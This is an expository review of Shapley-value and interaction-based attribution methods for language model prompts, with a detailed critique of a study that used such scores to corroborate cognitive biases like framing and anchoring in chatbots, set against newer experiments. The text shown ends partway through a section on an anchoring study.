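Step 4 gives every sampled combination equal weight, whereas Shapley's formula gives each very small or very large combination more weight than a medium-sized one. If the sample contains every combination, step 4 produces the Banzhaf value, which is a player's marginal contribution averaged with equal weight over all coalitions without that player. Suppose a response depends on three words and appears only when all three are present. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values add up to 3/4 instead of 1. If the sample contains only the n prompts from the first part of step 2, TokenSHAP ranks the pieces in the same order as deleting each one in turn and measuring how much the response changes.

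TokenSHAP's similarity measure can also mislead anyone studying decisions. It would treat a change from "You should go ahead with the operation" to "You should not go ahead with the operation" as small, because the two sentences share nearly all their words, but it could treat a rewording of the same advice as a large change.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts from a collection of instructions. A good method should give the inserted words less importance than the original ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked a language model to rate the words, and 0.017 for a baseline that assigned importance at random. The random baseline should show no difference, so its 0.017 probably reflects noise in the test, and TokenSHAP's lead over the baseline is about the same size. Horovicz and Goldshmidt say that TokenSHAP "significantly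 excelled", but they give no margin of error for the differences.

A second test compared estimates from samples of different sizes with values calculated from all combinations. Small samples were more reliable when they included every prompt with exactly one piece deleted. Adding more combinations improved the estimates only once the sample covered about 40 per cent of all combinations, which takes about 400 runs of the model for a ten-word prompt and over 400,000 for a twenty-word one.

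### When the answers are random

Chatbots usually choose tokens at random, so the same prompt can get different responses. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Shapley's axioms assume that each coalition has one fixed worth. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) worked out in *llmSHAP* which axioms still hold when that worth varies.

Efficiency is the first property to fail. With two words, A and B, the worth of A alone is used twice. It is added when A joins first and subtracted when B joins after A, so it normally cancels. But if the program runs the model separately each time and gets 0.9 and then 0.7, a difference of 0.2 remains. After averaging over the two orders, the credits add up to 0.1 more than the total.

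The table shows which axioms Naudot and colleagues prove or disprove for four methods. The last column gives the number of responses each method needs for a prompt with ten players.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy player | Responses for ten players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, with a new response each time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley values, with one stored response per coalition | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
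| Sliding window of three players | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Leaving out one player at a time | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

The sliding-window method computes Shapley values for a window of a few neighbouring players while keeping the rest of the prompt in place, then moves the window along by one player and repeats. It averages each player's credits over the windows that contain it. Players near the ends of the prompt are in fewer windows, so two players with identical roles can get different credits.

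The "yes" entries in the first row mean only that a word gets no credit if its measured contributions are all exactly zero, as Naudot and colleagues prove. When responses are random, even a word that has no influence on the model will usually have some nonzero measured contributions, and so will usually get some credit.

Storing one response per coalition restores all three axioms and saves a lot of computation, but the axioms then hold only for that particular set of random responses. Another run could give different credits that also satisfy the axioms. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored responses can make a model look less random than it is. They also consider averaging several responses per coalition, which makes the credits more stable but doesn't restore efficiency if the program draws new responses each time it evaluates a coalition. Storing and reusing the averages would make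 the credits more stable and restore efficiency, but the model would have to generate more responses.

They tried the methods on GPT-4.1 mini, asking it to name a disease from a list of symptoms, with each symptom as a player. The payoff was the similarity in meaning between the new answer and the original, which a second model measured. They compared each method's credits with those in the first row of the table. Stored responses gave the most consistent agreement, leaving out one symptom at a time gave the least, and the sliding window was in between. Because the standard of comparison was itself random, no method could be expected to match it perfectly.

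### Models that hide their probabilities

Reading the probability of "Yes" directly from the model avoids this randomness, because the probability depends on the prompt, not on which token the program draws. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can get these probabilities, but Shilpika and colleagues note that they are not easily available through a chatbot or a company's interface.

For a closed model, one can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, suggest marking each answer right or wrong and estimating the probability of a correct answer from several random seeds. The share of "Yes" answers can be estimated in the same way. If the true probability is 0.8, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of 4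 percentage points. For a prompt with ten players, 100 answers for each of the 1,024 coalitions would take 102,400 runs. Shapley's formula averages over many coalitions, so if each estimate has a similar standard error, the standard error of a single Shapley value is just under 1 percentage point. That is accurate enough to detect a large effect, but it takes a lot of computation for one prompt, and studies of reasoning biases need many prompts.

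### Words that work together

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives the review "Her acting never fails to impress" a 0.9 probability of being positive. Without "never" the probability is 0.1, without "fails" it is 0.2, and without either it is 0.6. Adding "never" lowers the probability by 0.4 if it is added first and raises it by 0.8 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.2. For "fails", the changes are -0.5 and +0.7, which average to +0.1. Both words therefore look mildly positive, even though each lowers the probability when added without the other. Kang and colleagues use this sentence to show how methods that credit words separately can miss a double negative.

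Interaction methods give credit to groups of words as well. SPEX does this by writing the model's output as a sum of terms that change sign. For the review, the sum is

probability = 0.45 ± 0.10 ± 0.05 ± 0.30.

The 0.45 is the average over the four versions of the sentence. The 0.10 is added if "never" is present and subtracted if it is absent, and the 0.05 works the same way for "fails". The 0.30 is for the pair, and is added when both words are present or both are absent, and subtracted when only one is present. The pair's term is much larger than the term for either word alone, so the interaction is now visible.

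A prompt with n words has 2ⁿ such terms. Kang and colleagues observed that in practice only a few are large, and SPEX relies on this. It runs the model on carefully chosen sets of masked prompts, each of which gives the sum of many terms. Because most terms are close to zero, such a sum often contains only one large term. SPEX then changes the masks in a fixed pattern. Each change either reverses the term's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words the term involves, so the sequence of reversals identifies the words. An error-correcting code, like those used in digital communication, recovers this sequence even when the measurements are noisy. SPEX can handle about 1,000 words or other pieces of input, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods.

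Kang and colleagues tested how well the explanations predicted the model's output for randomly masked prompts. On long film reviews and two sets of reading-comprehension questions, SPEX was up to 20 per cent more accurate than methods that credit each piece separately. In one question with 128 sentences of background, the three sentences that SPEX ranked as the most important group of that size were the same three that human annotators had marked as needed for the answer.

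SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input of 100 pieces. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this by a factor of ten. Large interactions tend to contain smaller ones, so if three words matter together, pairs of those words usually matter too. In the two tasks the paper examined, removing one word from an important group left another important group more than 80 per cent of the time. Models made of many decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains one to predict the language model's output on randomly masked prompts, then reads the interactions from the trees. Its predictions were about 15 to 25 per cent better than those of a Lasso regression that gave each piece its own weight.

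SHAP does much worse than that regression on the same measure. Butler and colleagues cite results in which its R² was below zero, meaning that always predicting the average output would have been more accurate. In the review, for example, SHAP's credits must match the model's output exactly for the full sentence and for the sentence without either word, so they predict a probability of 0.8 when only "never" is present and 0.7 when only "fails" is. The actual figures are 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an R² of −0.76. The best additive formula that doesn't have to match the full sentence gets 0.12, which is still poor because the interaction between the two words accounts for the other 88 per cent of the variation.

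This alone is not a fair reason to reject SHAP. A randomly masked prompt is missing half of its words on average, so the measure mostly tests how well a method predicts responses to fragments that nobody would write. SHAP is exact for the original prompt. But its credits don't show how the model produced its response, which is usually what a researcher looking for a reasoning bias wants to know.

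Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a reasoning error. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time when asked whether it was true that one should not pull it. SHAP gave the largest negative credits to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the usual version of the puzzle too well. The interaction fits that explanation, but it comes from a single prompt. It shows which words jointly make the wrong answer more likely, but finding out why would require testing other versions of the puzzle.

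SPEX's designers acknowledge that the method can fail if many interactions are large, that it may still need too many runs for a model that is expensive to run, and that a long list of word groups is hard to interpret.

### Cheaper methods

Leaving out one piece at a time takes only n + 1 runs, but it can miss information that appears twice. If a prompt gives the same fact in two sentences, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero. If the response depends entirely on that fact, each sentence's Shapley value is half the total.

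Regression represents each piece of the prompt as a variable that records whether the piece is present. Lauziere and colleagues used it to study how two open models completed "3+2=" after various instructions and worked examples, some of them wrong. They ran all 8,192 combinations and divided the probability of "5" in each by its probability after the question alone. The regression weights correlated at 0.969 and 0.997 with Shapley values that the team had adapted for instructions that can't appear together. This close agreement is unsurprising because both methods average over the same complete set of results. Regression saved no runs in this experiment, and would do so only if a sample of the combinations were enough.

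The regressions explained 72 and 76 per cent of the variation in the two models' scores, but they overestimated the score of the simplest prompt, the bare question. That score is 1 by definition, while the regressions predicted 1.6 for Mistral-7B and 3.3 for GPT-OSS-20B. Much of the difference between the prompts must therefore come from pieces acting together. For example, Lauziere and colleagues found that a second wrong example often did less damage than the first.

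A third option is to train a surrogate, a smaller model that learns which parts of a prompt go with which parts of a response. Rezaee and colleagues trained theirs on 20,000 responses from the language model. It then explained new prompts without running the language model. They compared it with a version of LIME that altered each prompt up to 1,000 times. At that maximum, the surrogate needed fewer runs of the language model in total once it had explained more than 20 prompts.

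Their results also show that which method looks best can depend on the payoff. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to write short biographies from lists of facts, and used each method to select the facts behind a given sentence. They then scored the sentence when the model saw only the selected facts, and subtracted its score when the model saw only the others. A larger difference is better. The three columns score the sentence by whether the model's new text implies it, by how similar the new text is in meaning, and by the sentence's log-probability.

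| Method | Implication | Similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Surrogate | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The third method looks for facts that share words with the sentence and doesn't use the language model. It ranks third on the first measure and first on the last.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found a similar pattern when they compared four published methods for crediting passages in a prompt. ContextCite fits a regression to random deletions, AttriBoT approximates leaving out one passage at a time, TracLLM combines a search with similar deletions, and TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar examples. The first test measured how well each method predicted the effect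 of deletions on the response's log-probability. ContextCite usually did best and TokenShapley worst, and on one dataset with Llama 3 8B they scored 0.97 and 0.39 out of 1. However, ContextCite works by fitting a formula to such changes. TracLLM did best in seven of nine comparisons on a second test, which measured whether the top-ranked passages were enough for a correct answer and whether removing them made the answer wrong. TokenShapley's results are weak evidence about Shapley values in general, because the method also depends on its search for examples.

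Trinh and colleagues found a weakness in all four methods. They trained the models on some of the information in the prompts and computed the scores again. Three of the methods now gave lower scores, because deleting a passage has less effect on a model that has already learned its content. The rankings changed for all four. A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model has learned its content elsewhere, and the methods did hardly better than chance at telling the two cases apart. The same ambiguity could affect prompts based on famous puzzles, which a model may recognise from only a few words.

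### What Shapley values preserve

Chen and Guo make the case for using Baseline Shapley on text, where each absent phrase is replaced by a fixed reference. They argue that an explanation of a financial text should agree with what experts expect, and they turn those expectations into formal properties. For instance:

- If a word raises the output, or leaves it unchanged, whatever the other words are, its credit is not negative.
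- If one word always produces at least as high an output as another in the same position, it gets at least as much credit there.

They prove that Baseline Shapley has both properties. It also meets Young's condition on marginal contributions, so one can compare the same word's credits in different models. The proofs work because a Shapley value is an average with positive weights. If every marginal contribution is positive, for example, the average must be too. Baseline Shapley lacks one property they considered, since its credits can't be used to compare the importance of different words in different models, such as "gross margin" in one and "earnings" in another.

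Chen and Guo illustrated the second property with FinBERT, a language model that rates financial text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). In a sentence reporting "strong earnings for this quarter", "strong" had a credit of 0.95. When they replaced it with "stable", the new word had a credit of 0.57. An analyst would expect "strong" to get more credit than "stable", and a method that reversed this order would be hard to trust.

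These guarantees support inferences from the model's behaviour to the credits, but not the reverse. For example, "never" and "fails" both have positive credits in the film review, although either word alone makes the review more negative. Chen and Guo sometimes draw conclusions that their theorems don't support. In a sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" received a credit of 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04, which they explain by the company's rapid growth and heavy investment. The credits show only that "gross margin" moved FinBERT's rating more than "earnings" did, relative to the neutral words "figure" and "item", not that the rating reflects anything about Tesla's business.

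In their most practical example, Chen and Guo used Shapley values to diagnose a classification error. Given a description of the Voleon Group, a hedge fund that uses AI, the industry classifier from the Upstart example assigned a probability of 64 per cent to technology and only 14 per cent to finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" had a credit of 0.50 for technology and −0.20 for finance, while "quantitative investment management" and "trading strategies" added only 0.11 and 0.06 for finance. Chen and Guo concluded that the classifier responds too little to financial terms and may need further training on financial text. Someone could check this by giving it descriptions of other investment firms, with and without any mention of AI.

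## What did the study that claimed to corroborate reasoning biases show?

Chen and Guo used Shapley values to trace one classifier's mistake to particular phrases. Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) made a larger claim in *CBEVAL*. They tested six language models for five biases known from human psychology, and used Shapley values to "decipher and corroborate the underlying biases in cognitive reasoning". The values would corroborate a bias only if they provided evidence for it beyond the models' answers.

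### The method

The players are words in the prompt, and the payoff is the probability of one answer token, such as "B". Shaikh and colleagues kept some scene-setting words in every coalition to limit the number of combinations, and divided the credit among the remaining words. The scores therefore add up to the difference between the answer's probability given the full prompt and its probability given the fixed words alone. The fixed words get no credit, however much they influence the answer. Shaikh and colleagues don't say whether they deleted the words left out of a coalition or replaced them, a choice that can change the scores.

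Shaikh and colleagues could get token probabilities only from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and Mistral Large, they relied on "subjective evaluation" of the written answers. Only half of the tests had a Shapley analysis.

| Test | Models that showed the effect, according to the paper | Shapley scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stock described by profits or losses | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 (the others refused to answer) | Yes |
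| Loss rates from 0 to 100 per cent | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | No |
| Jellybeans in a jar | All six | Yes |
| Letters in "barrier" | GPT-4o and Llama 3 | Yes |
| Colour of a shirt | All six | Yes |
| Essay grades | GPT-4o mini, among others | No |
| Police officer or mathematician | Most models, but not GPT-4o | No |
| Altered Monty Hall puzzles | All but Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No |

### Profits and losses

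To test for framing, Shaikh and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two stocks, A and B, to invest in. One prompt said that B "makes a profit 70% of the time", and another said that it "makes a loss 30% of the time". GPT-4o strongly preferred B in the first case and disfavored it in the second. In the first prompt, "B" and "70%" had the highest Shapley scores for the answer B, and "profit" had a moderate one. In the second, "loss" had the largest score in magnitude, and it was strongly negative. Shaikh and colleagues call this a classic example of the framing effect.

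The evidence for a framing effect is the change in GPT-4o's answer. The two sets of scores don't divide that change among the words, because each set divides the total for its own prompt. Imagine a model with no framing effect at all, which gives B a probability of 0.8 in both cases. Suppose that only two words are players, the number and "profit" or "loss", and that the model gives B these probabilities:

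| Words present | Profit prompt | Loss prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "profit" or "loss" only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "70%" or "30%" only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of "profit" or "loss" | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Shapley value of "70%" or "30%" | −0.05 | +0.35 |

The wording makes no difference to this model's answer, yet the scores differ greatly between the two prompts and "loss" has a negative score. Either pattern is therefore weak evidence of framing.

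Using the edits as players to divide the difference between the prompts would only reproduce the behavioural test's result. There are two edits, from "profit" to "loss" and from "70%" to "30%", and making only one of them describes a different stock. Both must be made together to keep the facts the same, and the credit for that combined edit is the difference between the two answers, which the test had already measured. Another option is to build the bias into the payoff, as *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) does for models that answer questions about images. Its payoff measures how far each part of the input pulls the model towards its "language prior", the answer that the model's language habits favour. The credits then divide a measure of the bias instead of the probability of one answer.

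The two stock prompts also aren't strictly equivalent. A stock that makes a profit 70 per cent of the time could break even the rest of the time, and a stock that makes a loss 30 per cent of the time might never make a profit. Neither prompt gives the size of the gains and losses or any information about stock A.

### The "cognitive bias barrier"

Shaikh and colleagues next varied the loss rate to find the highest rate that a model still treats as a good sign. They call this rate the cognitive bias barrier, and regard a higher barrier as evidence of more robust decision-making. GPT-4o preferred stock A at every loss rate above zero. GPT-4o mini preferred B at rates up to 20 per cent, so the researchers concluded that the smaller model had the higher barrier.

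According to the paper's text, however, the two models received different prompts. GPT-4o's prompt gave the loss rate of stock B, while GPT-4o mini's gave the loss rate of stock A. If that is right, GPT-4o mini's preference for B at low rates means it was avoiding the stock with known losses, just as GPT-4o did, and the conclusion doesn't follow. But according to the caption of one graph, GPT-4o mini received the prompt about stock B, which would make the conclusion possible.

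Even with matching prompts, GPT-4o's choices could partly reflect a preference for whichever option comes first. Running both prompts on both models would have separated these explanations, but it wouldn't have shown where the barrier should be, since that depends on the other stock's unstated prospects.

### Jellybeans

In the first anchoring test, six models had to estimate the number of jellybeans in a hidden jar. The prompt included the phrase "your friend guesses 750" and four possible answers: 50, 200, 800 and 1,200. All six models tended to choose 800. In the Shapley analysis, the option "C) 800" had the highest score and "750" the second highest.

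The high score for the option itself means little, because a model can hardly choose an answer that isn't in the prompt. The score for "750" is more informative. It is the only evidence Shaikh and colleagues have that the friend's guess affected the answers, because they report none for the question asked without it. Deleting the sentence about the friend and asking again would have been a simpler control.

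Even if the guess did make a difference, that may not have been a bias. The model can't see the jar, but the friend may have seen it, and a reasonable person with no other information would also choose the option closest to the friend's guess. Bose (2026) makes the same point in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* about a more careful experiment with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Bose used an index that is 0 if an anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimate moves as far as the anchor does. The median was exactly 0 for general-knowledge questions and about 0.95 for invented quantities. People score about 0.49. Bose notes that the anchor is the only information available for an invented quantity, so using it is arguably rational.

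### The letters in "barrier"

The second anchoring test asked how many times the letter "r" occurs in "barrier". The correct answer is three, but Shaikh and colleagues report that every leading model answered two. When they added "Your friend insists it's 4", GPT-4o and Llama 3 answered correctly. The token "4" had the second-highest Shapley score for the answer 3, after "r", and Shaikh and colleagues took this to confirm an anchoring effect.

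A move from 2 to 3 could happen because the number 4 pulled the estimate upwards or because the disagreement made the model count again. Shaikh and colleagues suggest the second explanation themselves when they write that the friend's count "prompts the model to reflect". In both cases "4" raises the probability of 3, so it gets a positive score.

Changing the number the friend insists on would distinguish anchoring from recounting. If the friend insists on 1, anchoring should keep the answer at 2 or lower it, while recounting should still produce 3. If the friend insists on 9, anchoring should push the answer above 3.

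In the original question, without the friend, the word "barrier" had a large negative score for the answer 3. Shaikh and colleagues say that this corroborates the model's mistake. The score means that, on average, the model gave 3 a lower probability when the prompt included the word whose letters it had to count. This is unsurprising, since the model gets this word wrong, and it doesn't explain why the model miscounts.

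### The red shirt

Shaikh and colleagues tested for priming, the influence of an earlier stimulus on a later response, by describing a friend who arrives at a fruit market in "his favourite bright red coloured shirt". They asked the models whether he was most likely to buy a banana, an apple, a pear or grapes. The models preferred the apple, and "bright red" had a high score for that answer.

As with the jellybeans, the Shapley analysis partly makes up for a missing control because it includes prompts without the colour. It suggests that the models didn't choose the apple only because apples are popular. Asking about a yellow shirt would have tested this more directly, since priming should then favour the banana.

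Priming in people is usually unconscious, and the stimulus is supposed to be irrelevant. Here the shirt is almost the only information about the friend in the prompt, and the word "favourite" suggests that he likes red. Someone guessing his choice of fruit might consciously use that clue.

### Do the scores add evidence?

In all four analyses, the scores come from the same output probabilities as the answers. The efficiency property fixes their total, so once the model strongly prefers an answer, some words will usually have high scores whether or not the preference is a bias. The size of the total therefore isn't separate evidence of bias.

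How the total is divided among the words does add information, because it depends on shortened prompts that the behavioural tests didn't include. It could also have been evidence against a bias. For example, the anchoring explanation would have looked weaker if "750" had scored close to zero.

A score supports one explanation over another only if the score is more likely when the first is true. "750", "4" and "red" would also get positive scores if the model were sensibly using a friend's guess, recounting after a disagreement or treating a favourite shirt as a clue. The scores help identify which words affect the answer. Calling that effect a bias also requires showing, from an analysis of the task, that those words should not have affected the answer.

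### Round numbers

GPT-4o mini's probability of answering stock A peaked at loss rates that were multiples of 10, which led Shaikh and colleagues to look for a preference for round numbers elsewhere. They had a model grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100, and the grades clustered on multiples of 5. The most common score was 65 in all their experiments with different datasets and measures.

This is good evidence of a habit, but not of a reasoning error. People often grade in steps of five too, and Shaikh and colleagues don't compare the grades with the ones the essays deserved. The habit may also have little to do with essays. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) found that models produce certain numbers more often than others even when prompted for random ones. For example, Llama tended to produce the highest scores, while Qwen and Mistral tended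 to produce 1. These tendencies changed considerably when the prompt also described a grading task, so a control prompt has to include that description.

Newer models still give mostly round numbers. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined models' investment advice and found that 89 to 100 per cent of the recommended percentages were multiples of 5, compared with 20 per cent if every whole number were equally likely. When the models had to search the web first, the share of multiples of 5 fell from 89–97 per cent to 63–69 per cent for the GPT-5.4 family, but only from 100 to 96 per cent for GPT-4o.

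### Familiar puzzles

The representativeness heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. One prompt described Mahesh as "great at mental arithmetic" and asked whether he was more likely to be a police officer or a winner of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics. "Police officer" is the better answer because police officers far outnumber Fields medallists. Most models, including GPT-4o mini, chose the medallist, but GPT-4o answered correctly.

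The other two prompts altered the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version, one of three doors hides a car. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door, which has no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door then wins with probability 2/3.

In the first altered version, two doors hide cars and the host opens the empty one, so switching makes no difference. In the second, two doors hide goats and one hides a deadly snake, and the host opens a door with a goat. If the host always reveals a goat, the snake is behind the contestant's door with probability 1/3 and behind the other closed door with probability 2/3, so the contestant should stay. GPT-4o reasoned incorrectly about both versions.

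Shaikh and colleagues conclude that the model follows patterns that were frequent in its training data. That is plausible, but repeating the solution to a famous puzzle is different from judging Mahesh by a stereotype.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) found a more extreme case in a decision model called Jev. The task was to say whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. The combination can't be more likely than the occupation alone. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the original question and wrong in all 500 runs of an edited version. A model that applied this rule would have answered both versions correctly, so Jev had probably learned the answer to the original.

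Newer models did better in other recent tests. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote new descriptions of people, each with a fitting statement and a less likely one. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the two statements together a lower probability than the less likely one alone, as logic requires.

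Jhang also tested whether models take base rates into account. Suppose that 1 per cent of cases are positive, and that a test flags 90 per cent of them and 10 per cent of negative cases. A flagged case then has only an 8.3 per cent chance of being positive. All the models came close to the correct answers on such problems, but the prompts included the base rate, whereas the model has to supply it in the Mahesh question.

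The error can return when a model simulates a person. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models simulated human respondents to the best-known problem of this type, about a woman called Linda. The simulated respondents rated her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, as real people do. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, the ratings were 4.72 and 2.46, a wider gap than between the human ratings of 3.38 and 2.43.

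### The comparison with attention

Shaikh and colleagues suggest that their scores are like an attention map of the model's "cognition process". Attention is the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. At each layer, the model computes weights that determine how much information each token receives from the others.

Shapley scores resemble attention weights only superficially. Attention weights can't be negative, so none could correspond to the strongly negative score of "loss". They also describe one step in processing a single prompt, whereas a Shapley score compares the final output across many prompts. Llama 3's model weights are public, so the researchers could have measured its attention and compared it with the scores, but they report no such comparison.

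Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, measured attention in two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral. They gave the models a question with options A and B, then added a user's incorrect suggestion that the answer was B. In the last layer, Vicuna's attention to "B" rose from 1.7 to 4.6 times its attention to "A", and Mistral's rose from 0.4 to 20 times.

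These figures come from one example. Sun and Kok also added up the attention to every "B" in the prompt, and the suggestion adds another "B", so part of the increase may reflect the longer prompt. Their data show that a change inside the models accompanied the wrong answer, but not that the change caused the answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) goes further by looking for the internal connections that carry an anchor's effect, which requires access to more than the model's outputs.

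### Novelty and limits

Shaikh and colleagues believe that their use of Shapley scores to corroborate biases is new. They also say that their method is similar to one that Behnam Mohammadi published earlier in 2024. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), a controlled study of anchoring, describes Mohammadi's method as a Shapley-based framework for attributing a model's decisions to parts of its prompt. TokenSHAP had also appeared before CBEval, Shaikh and colleagues' paper. The remaining claim to novelty is that they applied the scores to this set of biases and took them as corroboration, which is the weakest part of the argument.

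Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used a system prompt, a standing instruction, to make the models answer in the right format, and different instructions produced slightly different probabilities. They also didn't include o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering), which OpenAI released after they had finished most of their experiments.

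They also respond to Mohammadi's finding of token noise, in which a model's answers depend on wording that doesn't affect the question. They say that most of their prompts produce such strong preferences that rewording them or reordering the options makes little difference. They give no figures for these checks and acknowledge that rewording changed the graph for round numbers, although the peaks remained. A strong preference does make a small change less likely to reverse the answer. But the Shapley scores also depend on the model's answers to fragments of the prompt, where its preferences may be much weaker, so the scores could change even if the answer to the full prompt didn't.

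### Framing in newer models

Better-controlled experiments have since confirmed that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are sensitive to framing. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked models to choose between a guarantee of saving a third of what was at risk and a gamble on saving all of it. They presented each scenario in both gain and loss wording and randomised the order of the options. GPT-4o chose the safe option 100 per cent of the time with gain wording and 59 per cent with loss wording. GPT-4o mini chose it 83 and 23 per cent of the time, respectively. Across all six models, the gap between the two wordings ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points.

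The gap usually shrank when models could read more about the options before choosing. With four information cards, GPT-4o's gap was 6 points, but GPT-4o mini's was still 66. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so the smaller gaps may partly reflect good reasons to choose the safe option.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest recent equivalent of CBEval's stock question. It describes 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, giving either the chance of success or the chance of not succeeding. Unlike "70% profit" and "30% loss", these chances are exact complements. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and the wording changed the answer in 32.4 per cent of cases. The rate was 63 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 33 per cent for GPT-5 and 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues also ran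 the same prompts repeatedly on three models, and the answers varied much less between runs than between wordings.

Only 0.63 per cent of cases switched directly between "yes" and "no". Nearly all the changes involved "uncertain", which wasn't an option in CBEval's choice between two stocks. A forced choice can turn a modest shift in caution into a reversal, so GPT-4o's change of stock may make the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary advice.

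Researchers disagree about whether reasoning models are less sensitive to framing. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles. Conversational models chose differently depending on whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses, while reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 did not. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, on management decisions with answers on a scale. In all seven, the framing effect was the opposite of the human one. Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. Kraishan used only five scenarios for each bias, so the different results may come from the tasks.

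In Bose's experiment, gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect in a disease-outbreak scenario, with a gap of 2 percentage points. When Bose told the model that the task was a study of framing, the gap rose to 62 points. It reached 79 points in an invented scenario that the model is unlikely to have memorised. Bose tested only one scenario of each kind, but the result suggests that a model can produce a human-like bias because the prompt indicates what the experiment is supposed to show.

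### Anchoring in newer models

Kraishan found anchoring in the same direction as in humans in all seven models. The average score was 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean a shift towards the anchor. Asking the models to repeat the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced the effect slightly on all five anchoring items, but the reduction was too small to rule out chance.

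Jhang's experiment comes closer to separating anchoring from the reasonable use of evidence. Each prompt contained a number that was 1.5 times too high or too low, described as coming from either a random number generator or a reliable source. A careful reader should ignore the random number but might use the one from a reliable source. The random numbers had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the much smaller Qwen3-8B followed them almost completely, with an index of 0.95.

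An anchor may fail to shift a model's answer simply because the model can already produce the correct one. In a trial run, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many questions correctly that Jhang dropped both models from the planned significance tests for anchoring. The jellybean question has the opposite problem, because no model had access to the number of jellybeans in the jar.

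## Does the attribution agree with the bias when the two are measured separately?

An attribution used to support a claim of bias should at least rise and fall with the bias. Checking this requires measuring the two separately, which CBEval did not do. *Anchors in the Machine* (Felipe Valencia-Clavijo, November 2025, revised November 2026) measured both for the anchoring effect. The two measurements often disagreed, but this may be because they measure different things.

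### The anchoring experiment

The experiment is based on one that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw a 10 and 45 per cent among people who saw a 65.

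Valencia-Clavijo wrote five new questions, such as what percentage of UN members are Asian or French-speaking. Each appeared once with the anchors 10 and 65 and once with another pair 55 points apart, such as 35 and 90. Models are less likely to have memorised answers to these than to the original question. The original served only as a check, and Llama-2-7B's estimate on it jumped from 0.1 to 63, probably because the experiment was in its training data. The anchors supposedly came from a spinner or a game, so they gave no information about the answer, unlike the friend's guess in CBEval's jellybean test.

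The six models are small and openly available, so researchers can read their probabilities directly. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo recorded the log-probability of every whole-number answer from 0 to 100. The model's expected estimate is the average of these answers, weighted by their probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. The behavioural measure is how much this estimate rises when the high anchor replaces the low one.

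For the attribution, the players are four fields of the prompt, one of which holds the anchor, and the payoff is the log-probability of a candidate answer. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the anchor field's contribution to each of the 101 log-probabilities, averaged the results, and compared the averages for the high and low anchors. Contributions are measured in nats, and a rise of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

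The estimate rose in 58 of the 60 comparisons (ten for each model). Valencia-Clavijo reports a median shift of 7.17 points, compared with 20 in the human experiment. The median of the 60 individual shifts is 12.3 points, so the gap between models and people depends on how one summarises the results. This table gives each model's averages over its ten comparisons.

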